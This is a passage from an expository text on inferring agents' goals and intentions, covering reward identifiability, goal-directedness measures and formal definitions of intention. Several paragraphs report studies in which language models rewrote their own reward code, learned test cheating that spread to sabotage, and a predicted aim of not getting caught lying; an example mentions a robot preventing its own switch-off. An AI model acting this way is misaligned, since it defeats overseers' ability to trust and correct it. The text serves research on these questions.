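The observer can thus infer how much each food is worth from the animal's mistakes, which wasn't possible when it behaved perfectly. But if the observer doesn't know the reward for walking, all four columns of the shaping table still fit the animal's behaviour, because shaping doesn't change any of the advantages.

Noise makes comparisons more informative for the same reason. Someone who always prefers the better of two stretches of behaviour reveals only which one is better. If the person sometimes errs, and does so more often when the two are close in value, the frequency of errors also shows how much better one is than the other. Skalse and colleagues stress that this inference depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data, and that real people are rarely optimal or Boltzmann-rational.

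Much of this ambiguity is harmless if the observer only wants an optimal policy for the same environment, but it can be serious in a different one. While the path is sound, an attempt to leave A never ends with the animal still at A, so a learning algorithm could assign that outcome a reward of 1,000 without contradicting any observation. Once the path floods, an optimal policy for the learned reward would be to keep trying to leave A forever. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward learned from policies may be completely unconstrained where the transition probabilities have changed.

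### When the planner is also unknown

These results all assume that the observer knows how the agent gets from its reward to its policy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They call any procedure that turns a reward function into a policy a "planner", even if the procedure is biased or perverse. The observer has to find a planner $p$ and a reward $R$ such that $p(R) = \pi$.

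Any reward now fits, since one possible planner ignores the reward and always returns the same policy. Here are five explanations of "leave A, stay at B":

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Finds the best policy | Berries 1, nuts 2 |
| Ignores the reward and returns "leave A, stay at B" | 0 for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for leaving A or staying at B, 0 otherwise |
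| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for leaving A or staying at B, 0 otherwise |
| Finds the worst policy | Berries −1, nuts −2 |

Scientists usually choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something, and argue that it doesn't help here:

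1. Any planner and reward that fit the policy also generate it, because one only has to apply the planner to the reward. The policy is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair.
2. A few extra lines of code turn the policy into any of the three middle pairs in the table. These pairs are therefore about as simple as any that fit.
3. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward also takes only a few lines, so the last pair is about as simple as the first.

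Someone who wanted to help the animal should bring it nuts if the first pair is correct, but take the nuts away if the last one is. Watching the animal in other environments would not show which pair is correct, because an animal that plans perfectly to maximize a reward behaves the same everywhere as one that plans perfectly to minimize the negative of that reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that any reasonable account of a human being is more complex than the degenerate pairs, so preferring simpler accounts would lead to the wrong answer. A reasonable account has to specify the size of each bias. For example, an irrelevant number can affect what people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is irrational also vary between cultures and with the order in which questions are asked.

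This last claim is a conjecture, and it is less convincing for agents that reason well. The shortest description of a flawless chess player's policy may be "plan perfectly to win". The reasonable explanation would then be as simple as the degenerate ones, so simplicity would not rule it out. The argument about reversed signs applies to both flawless and flawed agents.

### Adding assumptions or looking inside

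In practice, inverse reinforcement learning assumes a particular planner, usually an optimal or noisily rational one. This works badly for people who make the same mistake repeatedly, because the method treats the mistake as something they want. Armstrong and Mindermann propose weaker "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They argue that people must already share some assumptions of this kind, because people often agree about one another's preferences and failings and could not do so from observation alone.

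Experiments that change the agent's reward provide another kind of evidence. If the nuts make the animal ill and it then stops going to B, its planner apparently does not ignore the reward. But the animal could also be choosing the lowest reward it can get. If the illness raised the worth of nuts from −2 to 0, staying with the berries, at −1 a step, is now its worst option. To exclude this explanation, we have to assume that being ill is bad for the animal.

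Researchers can also look at how the agent chooses its actions. Suppose they find that it stores a map of the sites, adds up a quantity along several routes and takes the route with the highest total. The explanations in which it ignores its reward or looks only one step ahead would then be false, even though they predict its behaviour perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns what can be inferred from a policy alone, so it doesn't count against this kind of evidence.

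The question of sign remains in a weaker form, because any quantity a system maximises is the negative of one it minimises. To decide which of the two the animal wants, we have to assume that agents mostly pursue what they want rather than flee from it. It is hard to see how anyone could attribute goals without this assumption.

### Preferences that no Markov reward expresses

For any single deterministic policy, a reward of 1 for every action it takes and 0 for every other action makes it the only optimal policy. But in 2021 David Abel and colleagues showed that rewards cannot express every preference about behaviour. In their set-up, as DeepMind (2021) describes it, Alice chooses a task and has to translate it into a learning signal for Bob. Her task may be a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies or an ordering of trajectories. Each type includes tasks that no Markov reward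 (one that depends only on the current step) can express.

The two sites provide a small example. Suppose Alice wants the animal to do the same thing everywhere, so she accepts "stay at A, stay at B" and "leave A, leave B" but rejects the two mixed policies. No Markov reward makes both acceptable policies better than both mixed ones. If one did, the best policy would have to be acceptable. Say it is staying at both sites. Leaving both sites is then either worse than that or equally good:

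- If it is worse, policy iteration can improve it by changing the action at one site, and the result is a mixed policy that is at least as good.
- If it is equally good, staying and leaving are tied at each site, so the mixed policies are optimal too.

The same argument works if leaving both sites is best. Alice could get what she wants by rewarding the animal for repeating its previous action. That reward is not Markov in the example, but it becomes Markov if the state includes the previous action. A defender of the reward hypothesis can therefore accept the result and say that Alice described the states too coarsely. This also means an observer can fail to find the reward behind some behaviour because of how they have defined the states.

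### Three things called the policy's goal

When people speak of a trained policy's goal, they may mean any of three things:

- **The training reward** is the signal the learning algorithm used to change the policy.
- **A fitting reward** is a reward function under which the behaviour is optimal, or as near to optimal as possible.
- **A steering state** is a state inside the agent that determines where its behaviour leads, as the input "be at B" does in a goal-conditioned policy.

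Suppose the nuts at B lie under the only tall tree in the area, and an animal whose training reward came from eating them has an internal state that guides it to tall trees. Rewards for nuts, for trees and for walking to B would all fit its behavior. But if the tree at B fell down and a tall tree grew at A, that state would lead the animal to A, where it would find no nuts.

An agent need not have all three. An animal that inherited its policy has no training reward of its own, and one whose policy has only two entries, "leave" and "stay", may have no steering state. Every policy has fitting rewards, even one filled in at random, so the existence of a fitting reward is no evidence that an agent has a goal. The next section considers stricter tests.

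### Whether trained policies aim at reward

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is Not the Optimization Target* argues against assuming that a policy trained by reward will try to get reward. An animal trained by REINFORCE doesn't need to represent the return and may never observe it. Training strengthens whatever computations led to the nuts, and these might concern nuts, trees or the way to B. On Turner's account, reward explains how the policy developed, much as natural selection explains an animal's instincts, but whether the policy aims at reward is a separate question.

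Some of the disagreement is about words. Psychologists often use "reward" for things an animal values, such as food, which makes it almost true by definition that animals pursue rewards, whereas Turner uses it for the signal that drives learning. His argument is also weaker for a planner that stores a reward function and searches for the policy that maximises it, because the agent then uses that function to choose.

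A more substantial objection is that training can select against a policy that pursues trees. Such a policy loses reward whenever a tree has no nuts or the nuts are somewhere else. If training includes enough of these cases, it will favour policies that follow the reward more closely, and a policy that represented the reward process itself would do well in all of them. Turner can reply that training never covers every case, and that it can only shape a policy by reinforcing what the policy actually does.

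*Reward Function Design* points out that a designer who penalises an AI system for lying and stealing can penalise only the lies and thefts that someone detects. The training signal therefore also fits the aim of not getting caught, and the essay predicts that the system will acquire that aim. The system would not be seeking reward for its own sake, but its aim would match the signal more closely than it matched the designer's wishes.

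### Goal misgeneralisation

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, published by Lauro Langosco and colleagues in 2022, describes the best-known experiments on this question. The researchers trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still avoided the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end. In a second game, agents learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and many still went to that corner after the researchers moved the cheese. The CoinRun agents failed much less often when a small share of the training levels had the coin somewhere else.

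In the original training levels, a reward for touching the coin and a reward for reaching the end matched successful play equally well. After the coin was moved, the reward for reaching the end matched the agents' behaviour better. But the agents may not have represented the end of the level as a goal, since a tendency to go right wherever the way is clear would produce much the same behaviour.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Ulisse Mini and colleagues studied the internals of one of the maze networks, which headed for the cheese in some mazes and for the corner in others. Eleven of its internal channels tracked where the cheese was, and changing their activity could draw the network towards a different square, though with only partial control. The network therefore had an internal representation of the cheese's location that could steer it, even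 though it often ignored the cheese. An observer who fitted a single reward to its behaviour would have missed that representation.

Later experiments with language models support parts of both Turner's argument and the objections to it. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues trained a model on a series of tasks it could cheat at, then gave it access to the code that computed its reward. In a small fraction of trials, the model rewrote the code, though nobody had trained it to do so. One would expect this from the selection objection, but the low rate suggests that reward was at most an occasional target.

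In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a model on programming tasks. The model learned to cheat on the tests, then behaved badly in unrelated situations too, including attempting sabotage. When the training instructions presented cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. Cheating earned the same reward in both cases, so the difference in its behaviour elsewhere must have come from what the model learned about the circumstances in which it cheated.

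## Formal tests for whether a policy is goal-directed

Every policy is optimal for some reward, such as a constant one, so optimality alone does not distinguish a system that pursues a goal from one that merely produces outputs. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) give the example of a broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees, behaviour that fits the goal of setting the temperature to 20 degrees. A rock's behaviour likewise fits the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock.

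Researchers have proposed several stricter tests. Most build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

### Whether the policy would change

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would adopt a different policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is optimal for reducing the flow, but it is not an agent by this definition because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

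In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it intends with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. An experimenter can change either probability:

| Moves as intended | Cheese on the right | Success if it goes right | Success if it goes left |
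|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | **0.70** | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | **0.70** |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | **0.70** |

The mouse passes the test if it goes right in the first case and switches to left in the other two, once it has had the chance to learn about the change.

To run the test, the experimenter needs a list of variables, here the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each variable has a mechanism, a rule for how it depends on the others, and the experimenter must be able to change these rules. The procedure changes one mechanism at a time and records which others respond. It then cuts a variable off from its effects and checks whether the response remains. If position no longer affects whether the mouse gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so it cares about position only as a means. The mouse adapts to the location of the cheese even though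 getting the cheese has no further effects in the model, so the procedure labels getting the cheese as the mouse's utility. The procedure labels the mouse's choice as a decision because the mouse would adapt to nothing if its choice had no effects.

A frozen policy usually fails this test. Suppose a flood keeps the animal at A whenever it tries to leave. An animal that can only follow "leave A, stay at B" will keep trying, but if we repeated its training after the flood, it would learn to stay at A. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the resulting policy. Likewise, a thermostat won't adapt if someone converts the heater into a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently had they known, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Butlin, by contrast, counts a trained system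 as an agent even when it can no longer learn. Both accounts trace the system's goal to the learning, so they differ mainly in which system they call the agent.

An animal that plans with a world model can pass without retraining, provided it finds out about the flood.

The agents that the procedure finds also depend on the level of detail in the model. When the actor and critic in an actor-critic system are modeled separately, the procedure finds two agents, an actor that follows the critic's estimates and a critic that tries to match those estimates to the reward. If the critic's estimates stay fixed, the actor doesn't respond to changes in the world. When the actor and critic are modeled as one system, the procedure finds a single agent that tries to influence the reward. Kenton and colleagues regard both descriptions as accurate.

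They prove that their procedure finds the correct agents, but only under strong assumptions, including that every agent responds optimally to every change. They also describe cases where it fails. It treats a person and a robot that share one utility as a single agent, and it misses any agent whose choice affects its own utility only by influencing another agent's decision.

### Predicting choices better than chance

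In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object that one can describe the same causal system with or without separate mechanism variables, and that the procedure finds an agent only when the description includes them. They also want to measure goal-directedness by degree instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better than random guessing one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given utility function.

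To make such predictions without assuming that the system is competent, they consider every level of expected utility a policy could achieve. For each level, they take the most random policy that achieves it, since this adds no other assumptions about the behaviour. In a Markov decision process, these policies form a family $\pi_\beta$, where $\beta$ says how reliably the policy favours actions that lead to high utility. A policy with $\beta = 0$ chooses at random, and one with a negative $\beta$ favours actions that lead to low utility. MEG uses whichever member of the family predicts best:

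$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \Big(\log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{m}\Big)\Big]$$

Here $U$ is the utility function, $m$ is the number of actions, and the sum runs over all the choices the system makes. The logarithms are natural.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on one side and moves towards it with probability 0.8. The best prediction also gives that move a probability of 0.8, so the average log probability of the mouse's choice is $0.8 \log 0.8 + 0.2 \log 0.2 = -0.50$. Random guessing gives $\log \frac{1}{2} = -0.69$, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

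This deals with the constant reward, because when all policies earn the same, the most random one picks actions uniformly at random and the score is 0. Rewarding a policy for its own actions is still a problem, because every deterministic policy then gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining utility over other variables, such as states. When they have no particular utility function in mind, they take the highest score over a class of them.

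For the animal with two feeding sites, let the utility of each move depend only on the site where the move ends, without discounting. The best prediction is then a fixed probability of ending at B, whichever site the animal starts the move from. Over ten moves, the highest scores are as follows:

| Policy | Starting at A | Starting at a random site |
|---|---|---|
| Leave A, stay at B | 6.9 | 6.9 |
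| Stay at A, leave B | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Stay at A, stay at B | 6.9 | 0 |
| Leave A, leave B | 0 | 0 |

An animal that always stays put seems to prefer site A if we only start it there. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure has this kind of limitation, because it covers only the situations the system meets. An animal that always walks to the other site is perfectly predictable but scores 0, because no preference for either site predicts what it does. A utility for changing sites would predict its behaviour, but with two sites this amounts to rewarding the action "leave".

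Multiplying the utility by a constant, even a negative one, does not change the score. An animal that always ends up at B therefore scores as highly for avoiding B as for seeking it, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed planners fit the same behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues suggest one could give a negative score to policies that do worse than chance.

They tested the measure in a grid world with a goal square, a cliff and a wind that sometimes blows the agent towards the cliff. When a policy took 10% of its actions at random, it scored 2.4 for the environment's reward and 26.1 for the best-fitting reward they found. When half its actions were random, the scores were 0.2 and 2.9. The environment's reward may have predicted the policies' actions so badly because policies in the family $\pi_\beta$ rarely make mistakes that lose a lot of reward, whereas the tested policies moved at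 random near the cliff as often as elsewhere.

Another experiment measured optimal policies with goal regions of increasing size. The score for the environment's reward fell from 37.8 with the smallest region to 18.9 with the largest. More policies do well when the goal is easy to reach, so success is weaker evidence that a policy is aiming at it. The score for the best-fitting reward stayed between 32 and 36 because the policies headed for the nearest goal squares, and a reward for those squares alone predicted that behavior well.

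A high score for a variable does not show that the agent values that variable for its own sake. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent affects an outcome only through an intermediate variable, it scores at least as highly for that variable as for the outcome. For example, suppose an animal goes to B only for the nuts, and its location determines what it eats. It then scores at least as highly for being at B as for eating nuts. Formal definitions of intention are meant to distinguish ends from means.

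### An agent or a device

A system can be much more predictable than chance without a goal being the best explanation. *Agents and Devices* (2018), by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, compares two kinds of description. A device description specifies how a system's outputs depend on its inputs, whereas an agent description explains the outputs by a goal. The method averages the probability of the observed behaviour over all device descriptions, giving $M_d$, and over all agent descriptions, giving $M_g$. If both kinds are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

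$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

As MacDermott and colleagues describe it, the method gives simpler goals more weight and allows agents to act at random some of the time.

A simplified version shows how the comparison works. Imagine $n$ feeding sites in a ring, where an animal can either stay at a site or move on to the next one. A device can have any of the $2^n$ possible tables of responses, all equally likely. An agent has one of the $n$ sites as its goal, again all equally likely, and it moves on until it gets there and then stays. Suppose we learn that the animal moves on from every site except one:

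| Sites | $M_d$ | $M_g$ | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1/1024 | 1/10 | 0.99 |

The two-site case illustrates one of Kenton and colleagues' objections. When a system has few possible behaviours, a list of its responses is so short that a goal can hardly improve on it. They also object that the method considers only what the system actually does, so it may classify a system as an agent when its behaviour is optimal by accident. In the ring of ten sites, an animal that had inherited the right table would get the same 0.99 as one that planned its route. This may be acceptable on Dennett's view, because a goal predicts both animals equally well. But if someone rearranged the ring, the planner could adapt and the animal with the table could not, so Kenton and colleagues' test would distinguish them.

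### Internal states as beliefs

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, consider a system's internal workings as well as its behaviour. In a POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, the agent receives observations but doesn't see the state directly. An ideal agent gives each possible state a probability, updates these by Bayes' rule and takes the best action given the updated probabilities.

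Biehl and Virgo start from a machine whose internal state changes with each input and determines its output. They then ask whether we can assign a belief to every internal state so that two conditions hold:

- When an input changes the internal state, the new state's belief is the one that Bayes' rule gives.
- The output in each internal state is an optimal action given the belief assigned to it.

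If so, the machine can be interpreted as solving the POMDP, and they call the machine and the POMDP together an agent.

For example, suppose fog hides which site an animal is at. At each step the animal smells either nuts or berries, and the smell is correct four times in five. It digs for nuts if it last smelled nuts and picks berries if it last smelled berries. It gets a reward of 1 for choosing the food that is there. It has two internal states, one for each smell, and remembers nothing else.

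If the animal stays at one site, its first smell of nuts should raise its probability of being near nuts from 0.5 to 0.8, and a second should raise it to 0.94. But its internal state is the same after both smells, and no single probability short of certainty fits both. An animal certain that nuts were there would never pick berries. In a different POMDP, the animal is at a new random site before each smell. Only the latest smell matters there, so 0.8 is always correct and the animal's actions are always optimal. We can therefore interpret the animal as a perfectly rational agent that believes it is constantly changing sites, even if it never moves. Biehl and Virgo accept such interpretations because they require beliefs to be consistent but not correct.

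The constant reward is a problem here too. If a POMDP has only one hidden state and every action earns the same reward, there is nothing to learn and every output is optimal, so it seems that any machine solves it. To conclude that a machine has a goal in a more interesting sense, we would need a rule for choosing among the POMDPs it solves.

The account is also too strict for many real systems because it requires exact Bayesian updating. An animal or neural network that only approximates Bayes' rule does not meet the definition, however sensibly it pursues food.

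### Comparing ways of sampling policies

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare how likely a policy is under different ways of sampling policies. One way is to pick a policy uniformly at random. Another is to pick a reward function at random and then take a policy that is nearly optimal for it. A third uses sparse rewards, which are close to zero in most states, because obtaining them should require looking further ahead. The goal-directedness of a policy $\pi_0$ is a ratio such as

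$$G(\pi_0) = \frac{P(\pi_0 \mid \text{random reward})}{P(\pi_0 \mid \text{random policy})}$$

In the two-site example, each of the four policies has a probability of 1/4 if we sample policies directly. To sample rewards instead, let walking earn 0, and let every direction on the graph of rewards for berries and nuts be equally likely. The probabilities are then the shares of directions for which each policy is optimal:

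| Policy | From a random reward | $G$ |
|---|---|---|
| Leave A, stay at B | 0.37 | 1.5 |
| Stay at A, leave B | 0.37 | 1.5 |
| Leave A, leave B | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Stay at A, stay at B | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Staying at both sites scores lowest, yet it had the maximum MEG when the animal started at A. The ratio also depends on how we sample rewards. If neither food could be harmful, an animal that always walked would score 0 instead of 1, because earning nothing would never be optimal.

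Listing every policy is impractical in larger problems, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to distinguish the two kinds of sample. If both kinds are equally common in training and the classifier gives a policy probability $c$ of coming from a reward, the ratio is $c/(1-c)$. In their experiments with ten states and four actions, the most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state. Policies that the classifier rated as more goal-directed stayed in the same state less often and kept more states within reach.

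They also fine-tuned versions of the language model Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems. One version learned from its prediction error on a single random token in each text, and another from its error on every token. A classifier trained on the models' internal activity to distinguish these two kinds of version could also do so for models fine-tuned on a different set of problems. It placed models trained on ten tokens per text between the two kinds.

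This is weak evidence about goals. Butlin requires an agent to learn from the consequences of its own outputs, and these models did not, because they all learned to predict existing text. The classifier seems to detect how much of each text contributed to training. Interpreting this as goal-directedness requires assuming that learning from a few tokens resembles planning for a distant reward.

### Dependence on a frame of reference

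All these measures depend on choices that the researcher makes. Abel and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable because agency itself is relative to a frame of reference. They use an account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. Each condition requires a choice:

- **Boundary.** A person using a stick might or might not count the stick as part of themselves. For a learning program, the boundary could enclose its whole neural network or just the last few layers.
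- **Source of action.** By Kenton and colleagues' test, the answer depends on which variables the causal model contains. They themselves note that if the model omits an agent's utility, the procedure labels the causes of that utility as the utility instead.
- **Goal.** Since every system fits some goal, we need a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.
- **Adaptation.** A policy gives different outputs for different inputs, but always responds to the same input in the same way. Whether it is adaptive depends on which changes in behaviour we count.

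How we define the state matters for language models. Suppose we tell a model with frozen weights that two buttons have swapped their effects, and it starts pressing the other button. If the state is just the position in the game, the model has adopted a new policy and passes Kenton and colleagues' test. If the state also includes our message, the model is following the same policy as before.

Abel and colleagues give a philosophical argument, with no formal definition of a frame and no proof. Their examples show that we have to choose a frame, but not that every choice is equally good, although they call these choices arbitrary. Speed is also relative to a frame of reference, but the road is still the right frame for enforcing a speed limit. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that we might choose frames by how well they help to predict or explain behaviour.

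### The beholder objection

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If Dennett is right, several attributions of goals can be equally valid, as long as each yields successful predictions in its own context. Measuring goal-directedness would then show how well a formal model fits a system, not what goals the system has.

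Some of their examples concern goals that behaviour cannot reveal. A mouse that searches for cheese where there is none has an MEG of 0 for getting cheese, just like a mouse that wanders aimlessly. This is a problem only if a score of 0 means that the mouse does not have that goal. MacDermott and colleagues explicitly reject that interpretation, since their measure concerns the evidence for a goal.

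Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that goals are hard to specify. A mouse that goes for cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. We could swap the piece of cheese for another to separate the first two possibilities, but there will always be finer distinctions that we haven't tested. This limits how exactly we can describe the mouse's goal, but a mouse that reliably reaches cheese still differs from one that doesn't.

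Another objection is that agents influence one another. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on the other's strategy, and the calculations quickly become infeasible. This is a serious practical problem, but a quantity can be well defined even if it is too hard to compute.

Looking inside the system may not settle the matter either, because different mechanisms can pursue the same goal. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained a second classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. However, it used the networks' raw weights, not their activity, and none of the networks acted on an environment, so the result gives little reason to doubt studies such as those on Sokoban, in which researchers changed a network's route by altering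 its activity.

Rajcic and Søgaard discuss a 2025 method by Tom Everitt and colleagues that tries to distinguish a language model's lack of ability from a lack of willingness. The method measures the model's abilities in controlled settings, then calculates the best performance those abilities allow on a larger task. Suppose a task has three independent parts, and a model succeeds at each one 90% of the time when it attempts them separately. It should then complete the whole task about 73% of the time. If it succeeds only half the time, it may not be making full use of its abilities. But it may also have trouble combining the parts, so the method needs to measure that ability too.

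### What a defender can concede

A defender of these measures can accept that every score depends on a choice of variables, possible goals and starting situations. They can also accept that a low score does not rule out a goal, and that several goals may score equally well. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

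The defender doesn't have to accept that the scores depend only on the observer. Two researchers who make the same choices should get the same result, which may not be the one they hoped for. In the two-site example, an animal that always walks has a MEG of 0 for both sites, even if the observer is convinced that it prefers one of them. This conflicts with Rajcic and Søgaard's claim that anyone who looks for intentional behaviour will find it.

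The defender can also require a goal to keep predicting behaviour when circumstances change. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that this might distinguish true goals from spurious ones, but leave it to future work. While the only tall tree stands over the nuts at B, utilities for nuts, for trees and for being at B all perfectly predict the moves of the animal that is guided to tall trees. If that tree falls and another grows at A, the animal will go to A and stay there. Over ten moves before the change and ten after it, with the same $\beta$ throughout, the utility for trees scores 13.9 and the other two score 0. We would need another change, such as putting up a pole, to find out whether the animal seeks tall trees or any tall object.

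## Which effects a policy is chosen for: ends, means and side effects

When the animal at A goes to B, it leaves footprints in the mud on the way, arrives at B and eats nuts there. If it goes for the nuts, being at B is a means to eating them and the footprints are a side effect. All three effects follow from the same policy, so an observer can predict every move without knowing which effect is the end, which is the means and which is the side effect.

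Philosophers draw this distinction for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates it with two bombers. One kills civilians intentionally, as a means of weakening the enemy's resolve. The other attacks a military target, foreseeing but not intending that the bombs will kill just as many civilians. According to the doctrine, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, causing a harm as a side effect can be permissible even when causing it as a means to the same good end would be wrong.

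Computer scientists have not agreed on a formal definition of intention. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that a leading textbook calls the attempt to find one "the road to hell". One recent proposal concerns the intention *with which* an agent acts, as opposed to Bratman's topic of commitment to a plan. It comes from Francis Rhys Ward, Matt MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. (Zina Ward, who proposed the test for directive representations, is a different author.)

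### Guaranteeing the outcome

An agent can be said to intend an outcome of its policy if some other policy would have served the agent just as well had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. Suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If the insurance money were coming anyway, Bob would rather keep his garage, so he intends to get the money. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy it.

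To make this exact, Ward and colleagues use a structural causal influence model. It has a variable for the agent's decision, one or more for its utility, and others for the rest of the situation. Each variable except the decision is a function of its direct causes. All randomness comes from background variables, and a setting is one complete assignment of values to them.

Suppose the agent follows policy $\pi$. It intends the outcome of a variable $O$ in a setting $e$ if there are a reference policy $\hat\pi$, a set of variables $Y$ that includes $O$, and a choice of settings $W$ that includes $e$ for $O$, such that

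$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[\,U_{Y_{\pi \mid W}}\big]$$

and no smaller choice of variables or settings will do. The left side is the expected utility $U$ of the agent's own policy. The right side is what the reference policy would earn if, in the settings $W$ only, the variables $Y$ took the values that $\pi$ would have given them.

The reference policies are the alternatives with which we compare the agent's choice. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018), on which Ward and colleagues build, uses an example to show that what an agent intends depends on these alternatives. A man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is having no job, he intends both results. If the alternative is another job that pays the same and would please his parents, he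 intends only to impress his girlfriend, because he would have earned the money either way.

The set may need several variables because people often act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. Someone may give to charity to help people, to look generous and to pay less tax, but would keep the money if only one of these reasons applied. The requirement that the set be as small as possible excludes effects that contribute nothing to the decision, such as receiving the charity's newsletter. The same requirement, applied to settings, excludes outcomes that would have happened by luck.

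### A recommender system

Ward and colleagues illustrate the definition with a system that recommends videos. It earns 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise. Half of the users prefer comedy and half prefer drama, and the system is told which each user prefers. Users watch anything that matches their preference and anything addictive. The system can earn 1 every time either by matching each user's preference or by showing everyone addictive content.

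Suppose it shows addictive content. Ward and colleagues conclude that it intends users to watch, because if they were going to watch anyway, any other policy would be just as good. The exact result depends on the reference policy:

| Reference policy | Expected utility | Who must be guaranteed to watch to raise it to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Show each user the genre they don't prefer | 0 | Everyone |
| Show everyone comedy | 0.5 | Users who prefer drama |
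| Show each user the genre they prefer | 1 | Nobody |

In the last row, the test finds no intention because the reference policy already does as well as the agent's own without any outcome being guaranteed. This makes sense if we are asking why the system shows addictive content *rather than* what users prefer, since wanting them to watch doesn't explain that choice. The test can find an intention only if the reference policy does worse than the agent's own.

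Now suppose one user in five falls asleep with the app running, which counts as watching whatever the system shows. Always showing the wrong genre then earns 0.2. Guaranteeing that awake users will watch raises this to 1 without any guarantee about the sleepers, so the system intends the awake users to watch but has no such intention for the sleepers.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition can give the opposite answer. They first ask which variables the agent intends to affect, using a test much like the one above but without the restriction to settings. They then say that the agent intends each of these variables to take its best possible value. This correctly implies that a surgeon who attempts a dangerous operation intends the patient to live, even if the patient dies. But suppose the system earns the most from users who fall asleep and leave the app on all night. The definition then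 implies that the system intends only that users watch in their sleep, although nothing it shows makes them fall asleep. Ward and colleagues prove that their definition excludes such cases. Under it, an agent intends an outcome only if its decision is an actual cause of that outcome according to the agent's own model of the world.

### Nuts, location and footprints

The animal's journey has one end, one means and one side effect. To make the side effect unwelcome, suppose the footprints lead a fox to the animal, at a total cost of 3. "Leave A, stay at B" is then worth 15 starting from A, instead of 18. The reference policy, "stay at A, stay at B", is worth 10. The test guarantees one effect at a time, starting one step from now:

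| Guaranteed anyway | Value of the reference policy | At least 15? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | No |
| The animal eats nuts | 19 | Yes |
| The animal is at B | 19 | Yes |
| There are footprints | 7 | No |

If nuts were going to appear at A, the animal could eat berries for one step and then nuts forever, which is worth $1 + 18 = 19$. The same would be true if something were going to carry it to B. The animal therefore intends to eat nuts and to be at B. It doesn't intend to leave footprints, even though it may know it will.

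Guaranteeing both the location and the footprints would also be enough, since the reference policy would then be worth 16. But the footprints still aren't intended, because guaranteeing the location alone is enough.

The test doesn't distinguish the end from the means. Ward and colleagues want it to count both as intended, following the computer scientist Hal Ashton's requirement that anyone who intends an end also intends the necessary steps towards it. In their example, a robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, to operate the machine and to prevent anyone from switching it off first. To identify the end, we have to know what the utility depends on directly, or break the connection between the means and the end. If the nuts at B disappeared, the animal would no longer value being there, but nuts at A would still be worth eating.

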